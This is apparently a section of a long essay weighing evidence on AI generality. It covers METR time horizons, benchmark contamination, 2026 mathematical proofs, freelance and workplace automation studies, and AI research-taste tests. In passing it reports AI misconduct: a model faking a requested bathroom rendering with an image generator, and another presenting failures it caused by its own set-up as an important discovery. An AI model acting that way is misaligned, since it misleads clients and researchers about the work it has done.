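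Strands Agents, a project that makes software for running AI agents, used its own harness to raise the ARC-AGI-3 score of an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. To judge generality, we should know whether engineers used the same harness for everything or changed it to suit the test. We can treat a single harness that works for games, office software and legal research as part of a general system, but if each job needs a new one, some of the generality belongs to the engineers, as Chollet said of chess programs.

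### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes with a given probability. METR plots each model's time horizon on a chart. Enthusiasts have used the chart to argue that AGI is close, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes, and safety campaigners have used it to argue that disaster is close.

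METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent attempts the same task several times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than twenty hours.

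METR (2026) then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the model's record of passes and fails most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

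A model can reliably succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks it attempted that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the task times came to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

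### Twelve hours or seventy minutes

Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can work by itself for 12 hours at 50% reliability, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. These numbers appear to belong to an older model. METR gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, and its analysis implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. Horizons also measure the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

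The two numbers are enough to work out the rest of the curve, with times in minutes:

- The slope is β = ln 4 / ln(720/70) ≈ 1.386 / 2.331 ≈ 0.595.
- For a five-minute task, (5/720)^0.595 ≈ 0.052, so p ≈ 1/1.052 ≈ 95%.
- For a forty-hour task, (2,400/720)^0.595 ≈ 2.05, so p ≈ 1/3.05 ≈ 33%.

The chance of success therefore falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. It is 95% for tasks that take a person five minutes and 33% for tasks 480 times as long, which take a 40-hour week. A model like this can sometimes finish a week's work, but few employers would accept an assistant that failed at about one in twenty five-minute jobs.

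The curve is also relevant to LeCun's argument that errors accumulate. If a 100-minute task were 20 five-minute tasks in a row, each with a 95% chance of success, and one failure ruined the whole task, the model would succeed 36% of the time (0.95^20). The curve gives 76%. Longer tasks are evidently not chains of independent steps, and a likely reason is that the agent notices and fixes some of its mistakes.

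The short end of the curve roughly matches the data. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take a person up to four minutes. The long end is guesswork, since none of the test tasks took more than thirty hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

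Even the 12-hour estimate is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the estimate falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a handful of public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The fitting method can also produce a lower estimate when a model does better. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours because the curve no longer had to stay flat to account for a few failures on easy tasks.

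### What the trend says about generality

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. It doubled every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, gives results from a new suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours.

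Equal multiples on this chart don't represent equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI has units of constant size, so the shape of a line on a chart can't by itself prove that progress is steady or explosive.

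Fithian's finding probably explains some of the rapid growth from GPT-4, which had a horizon of under four minutes, to the models of early 2025, which had horizons of about an hour. It can't explain the growth since then. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours about ten months later. That is a doubling roughly every four months on the steeper part of Fithian's scale.

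The bigger limitation is that the tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and computer security, each with a clear goal that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. So AI has no single horizon, and a horizon of a week in software may correspond to one of minutes in another field.

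Messier tasks are harder for models even within software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original data, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, which resemble real work more closely. That result is old, and today's models would do much better. But METR's November update tested tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two failures. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Two tasks are a small sample, but these results are what we should expect if models have become much better at work they can practise against an automatic check than at other work.

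### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence against the view that models only repeat what they have read. In November 2026, AI helped researchers prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove it.

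In the same month, OpenAI settled how quickly computers can multiply large matrices, or grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Over several decades, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true answer to be 2. OpenAI's AI-generated proof shows that it is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, an exponent of 9/4 reduces a trillion steps to a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can be large enough to make a method useless in practice. Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that OpenAI published the faster method in October and that outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper adds that no method can do better.

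On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026). You can match the points of an exotic sphere continuously with those of an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but every such matching has a crease somewhere. The proof checker Lean has verified the main result.

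No model can have memorised these proofs, because nobody had them before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues objected that models had recombined known techniques on problems that were sometimes merely obscure. The part about obscurity doesn't apply here, because the Riemann hypothesis was never obscure. The new proofs may still recombine known techniques, but so do most human proofs, and a critic who accepts those as intelligent needs a different reason to reject the new ones.

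It is less clear whether the results show generality. Number theory, the theory of algorithms and topology are quite different subjects, so the models are at least general within mathematics. But in mathematics, as in programming, developers can train models by checking their answers automatically. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in those two fields, and suggested that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

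An advocate can answer that a proof checker verifies only the finished steps. The model still has to choose which idea to try, when to give up on an approach and which intermediate result is worth proving. Those choices take something like judgment, and a model that solves problems of this size must be good at them. The METR results suggest that this kind of judgment doesn't yet carry over well to designing a useful test or weighing a philosophical argument. The AGI Society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems, because an internal model's proof and Astra's skill at games don't show that any one system can do both.

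### Contamination and faulty tests

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The most damaging example is SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability. It gives a model real bug reports from public software projects and runs each project's own tests to see whether the model has fixed the bug. The best models were scoring around 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting these scores, as Landgrebe and Smith recount.

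OpenAI's staff examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because a strong model did not solve them consistently. They found serious faults in 82, which is 59.4% of the problems examined and about 16% of the benchmark. People sometimes quote the 59.4% as if it applied to the whole benchmark. Many of the faults made models look worse than they were, because the tests rejected solutions that worked.

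The auditors also found that models from several companies could recite some of the official solutions from memory, which inflated their scores. The two errors don't cancel out. If the faults had made all 82 problems impossible to solve honestly, the best honest score would have been about 84%, and anything higher would have suggested memorisation rather than skill. A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, included private code that models could not have seen. Leading models first scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored more than 70% on the older test. SWE-bench Pro's problems are also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of that gap, and nobody knows how much.

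Other benchmarks have similar problems. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models guessed it, which is hard to do without having seen the question. A review of 55 studies found no method of detecting contamination that works reliably in every setting. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Even if the versions were equally good, luck would have inflated the best score.

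The general problem is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. It is a strong reason to discount scores on an old public exam, a weaker reason to discount scores on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, and no reason to doubt a computer-checked proof of a famous open problem. ARC Prize takes money from the companies it tests. To protect its results, it has set up an academic panel to audit its procedures, as it explained when five AI laboratories became sponsors.

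Results on the hidden games also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on new, held-out material. But training on similar material is still allowed, and a critic can fairly say that developers aimed at ARC-AGI-3 for six months before Astra's release. Answering that objection would require testing models on a new kind of task the day the task is announced, as ARC Prize did in March 2026, when the models of that time failed. The next surprise test will be better evidence about generality than a gain of another point or two on the existing tests.

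### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Most benchmarks get harder as models improve, but Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They included only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide the worst.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. This weakens the argument of critics who rely on lists of silly mistakes, because the exam consists of questions that invite such mistakes. However, when Kelly and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly every time, including in slightly different versions, the average fell to 86%.

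The fall shows that the models don't always fail the same questions. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, its consistency score would still be 97%. Instead, on roughly one question in ten, the models were right on some attempts but not others. Toby Walsh's search for trivial things that a model can't do will therefore find fewer and fewer, but a user still can't be sure that a model will do a trivial thing on any given attempt.

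People make careless mistakes too. METR's analysis of its own curve mentions research in which people fail at trivial tasks in about 0.5% to 1% of attempts. The best models' error rate of 2% to 4% is several times higher, though the comparison is rough, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already answered wrongly. The difference would be noticeable in an office job that involves hundreds of small tasks a week.

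Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. More reasoning can correct a bad argument, but it can't do much when a model has miscounted the objects in a picture. Visual processing is one of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, so a model that misreads pictures would lose marks under that definition even if it could prove famous theorems.

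## What AI does in real work and in AI research

Calling AGI an engineering goal implies that it is possible and that engineers can state what it requires, test parts against those requirements, estimate the cost and diagnose failures. Nobody can do this for a time machine, but NASA's engineers could do it for a moon landing in 1961, before anyone had been to the moon. They knew, for example, that a spacecraft had to leave the Earth at about 11 kilometres a second, and they could measure each engine against that requirement. They expected to spend about $20 billion and spent about $25 billion. When a rocket exploded, they could usually find the part that had failed.

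Definitions of AGI differ, so it has no agreed requirements. But clients and employers routinely state requirements and reject work that doesn't meet them. Studies of AI at work therefore give a better idea than most benchmarks of how far AGI resembles the moon landing.

### Invention, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean like earlier technologies, including electricity and the internet, not unimportant. In slides about the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the LLM, from the development of products that use it, such as a code editor, and from the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed, and he warns that testing a model doesn't show whether products are useful.

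Their best-known precedent is the electrification of factories. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electricity took about forty years to raise productivity much. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, which saved little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor to suit the order of production and reorganised the work.

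Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AGI is not a milestone*, on their blog AI Snake Oil, that a company's announcement of AGI should not change what businesses or governments do. They argue that reaching AGI, unlike building the atomic bomb, would be neither obvious to observers nor immediate in its effects. They add that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world as well as the machine. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people.

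They are right about announcements, but the factory is an imperfect precedent. A system that did most cognitive work could write the new software, train the staff and plan the reorganisation, while an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. The system would still have to wait for regulators, customers and construction crews, so an accounting firm might adopt it much faster than factories adopted electricity, but a hospital might be hardly any faster.

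In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects that gradual effects, at least at first, don't make AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption.

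### Programmers write much more than they release

Software is a good test of that forecast, because programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

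AI doesn't explain all of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. By this comparison, AI raised output by about 46%. Output rose by around 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. AI users made no clear extra gain after any of three new models came out, but this result is imprecise because few developers were still working without AI by then. The gain from AI was about 44% in newer code projects and only 12% in those begun before 2022, where it could have been chance. This pattern looks a little like the factories, where the benefits depended on experience and a suitable building.

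The difficulty shifted to checking the code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Programmers did not undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, which suggests that quality held up, at least in the short run.

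The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times. The value of the added code is less certain than its cost, because He and colleagues could measure how much was added but not what it was worth.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work closer to the point where it reaches customers. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

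| What developers produced | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects they contributed to | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Code has to pass through steps that people still do, such as reviewing it and deciding what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code can't replace human effort at all. A simplified version of their model, with a single step and equal weights, shows what this implies:

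output = ((code^−3 + human effort^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 2.8 raises output only to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. But if the human steps also become 2.8 times as fast, output rises to 2.8.

Automating most of a job may achieve far less than automating all of it, because the remaining steps limit the gains. Critics can use this to explain why impressive tools have had modest effects. It also makes those effects weak evidence about AGI, since a system that could do the remaining steps would remove the limit.

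More software doesn't guarantee more use, either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing a whole job. It consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

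In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, or 38 of the 240. (The first reports gave 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that the judges had then scored only 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test.) Some of the improvement came from the harness, which gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would.

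The judges can often say what went wrong. One client wanted a ring redesigned around a different stone, and Fable 5 produced a good-looking model with crude, rounded prongs. Another wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a new bathroom, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake the picture. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but for now, measuring the true success rate requires people to inspect the files.

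The average project was worth $600, and the evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If every attempt used the full budget, a client who gave the model all 240 projects would pay about $950 for each acceptable result ($150 / 0.158), and someone would still have to check the work. A client who knew in advance which projects the model could do would pay far less.

METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer. This holds well enough in software, but on the Remote Labor Index, AI's success did not fall as projects got longer. Current models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can sometimes do quickly, yet they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Nobody can therefore use a software time horizon to predict when AI will be able to do other remote work.

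### Two-thirds of a job

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 of its ordinary tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. But Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

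One mistake Astra made while running a small pilot experiment on other models shows why. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. A competent researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples.

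A simple calculation shows how a model can meet most of the standards and finish almost nothing. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 93% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because real requirements aren't independent and some are much harder than others. They support the critics' view of current AI, since a model can score well on average and still finish almost no work, and OpenAI's definition of AGI requires finished work. They also support the advocates' view of the near future, because the last steady gains in quality can turn a useless assistant into a reliable one quite suddenly. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance projects in under nine months is consistent with that.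 But if the requirements that models miss all depend on judgment, and judgment improves slowly, the models could stay at two-thirds for a long time.

Epoch's score is biased against AI. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now automates part of that work. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always show AI failing at the tasks that remain. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models still did not meet the employee standard.

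Tests like these can also overstate what AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is, or find out from a colleague why the last attempt failed. A perfect score would therefore not show that AI could do the whole job.

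People who use the models can judge them more favorably by asking a narrower question. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, meaning almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### A diagnosis and a shop

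Medicine has produced some of AI's best results. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

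This is better evidence than a multiple-choice exam, because the system had to choose what to find out. The hard cases probably make the gap look too large, since a generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist. Simulated patients also give clear answers and never leave before their test results come back. The study shows that AI can do a central part of a doctor's job very well, but not how patients would fare if AI did all of it.

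Running a shop involves easier but constant decisions. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model manage a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and staff talked it into discounts. Huxiu reports that in a later, larger trial, a San Francisco shop under an AI manager lost $62,000 in its first four months, and that the AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' leave requests without enough thought.

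The loss itself proves little, because many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months and nobody ran a second shop with a human manager for comparison. The mistakes are more informative. Paying rent is much easier than diagnosing a rare disease, but the manager has to remember it without being prompted while handling everything else. A model could lack this ability and still do extremely well on tests.

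### Young workers' jobs

If AI could do most jobs, the effect would presumably show up in employment, and some economists think it has begun to. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Companies in France have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not clearly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring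 decline* (November 2026).

Other evidence links AI to more work for people. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

Even a clear fall in employment would be weak evidence that AGI is near. Narrow machines have replaced workers since the power loom, and a company can stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to improve, whether or not it does. High interest rates can also reduce hiring in the same offices that use AI. Steady employment wouldn't show that AGI is far away either, because companies might take years to adopt it or might use it to produce more with the same staff.

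### AI that does AI research

AI research is the one kind of work that could change the speed of all the others, because if AI speeds it up, the next models arrive sooner and may speed it up further. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but signs of AI authorship are less common in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found such signs in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied. That figure is a minimum, because programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace.

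The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much of the research it does. A laboratory that writes code ten times faster still has to decide which experiments to run, wait for its computers to finish them and work out what the results mean. Researchers call skill at choosing and interpreting experiments "research taste", and until recently nobody had measured it separately from programming.

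*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results but never writes code. A second agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports back. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each run gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and could not use AI to design their experiments. Models are compared with the best human attempt at each task.

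They score taste by how much computing it saves:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours to reach a score / model's chip-hours to reach the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The estimate is rough because it is based on only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

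The quality of the final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled at a steady rate of about once every 14.6 months. Both trends can be right if progress within a task gets harder with time. A model may reach the expert's best score in half the time and then add very little in the other half. People who expect an explosion in AI research tend to quote the first trend, but a laboratory that wants discoveries nobody else could make should care at least as much about the second.

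Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and a clear score. They supplied the problem too, and choosing a problem is a different skill. Anthropic has built a test, also called TASTE, in which a model predicts which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest effort, and guessing would score 50%. This fits METR's result, reported by Newsroom America, that models failed to design useful new tests of AI.

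The results still make a large difference to forecasts. Some forecasters model research progress as taste multiplied by the number of experiments, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the speed of every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into one such model, from Kokotajlo's group. The chance that improvements in taste alone, without more computing power, would set off ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this substitution naive because it assumes that a trend from eight small tasks holds for the laboratories' largest projects and continues for years.

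Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, because they expect it to be held back by the cost of computing, the slow collection of real-world data and researchers' habit of following popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong, and that AI might then have some sudden effects even if most industries adopted it slowly. They want early-warning systems for that possibility, and TasteVal is a reasonable start on one. They also note that AI could begin to improve itself before it met any definition of AGI, or long afterwards. For example, a system that can't be trusted to manage a shop's money might still be very good at choosing the next training experiment.

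### What a given score costs

Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is far from typical, since a rate of 13-fold a year would give a fall of about 47-fold in 18 months.

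Spending on AI can rise even as models get cheaper. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending twenty times as much on AI per developer after nine months, because its programmers used it far more, and Fable 5 needed three times the budget of other models on the freelance projects. People tend to spend the savings on harder tasks.

The 13-fold figure also applies only to scores that some model has already reached. It is a good guide to what today's best work will cost in 2028, and the falling price makes wide adoption more likely once a model can do a job. But it can't be used to estimate the cost of building a model that runs a shop well for a year, because no one has built one or knows whether more training would be enough. NASA could estimate the cost of a moon landing in 1961 because its engineers already knew what kind of machine would get there.
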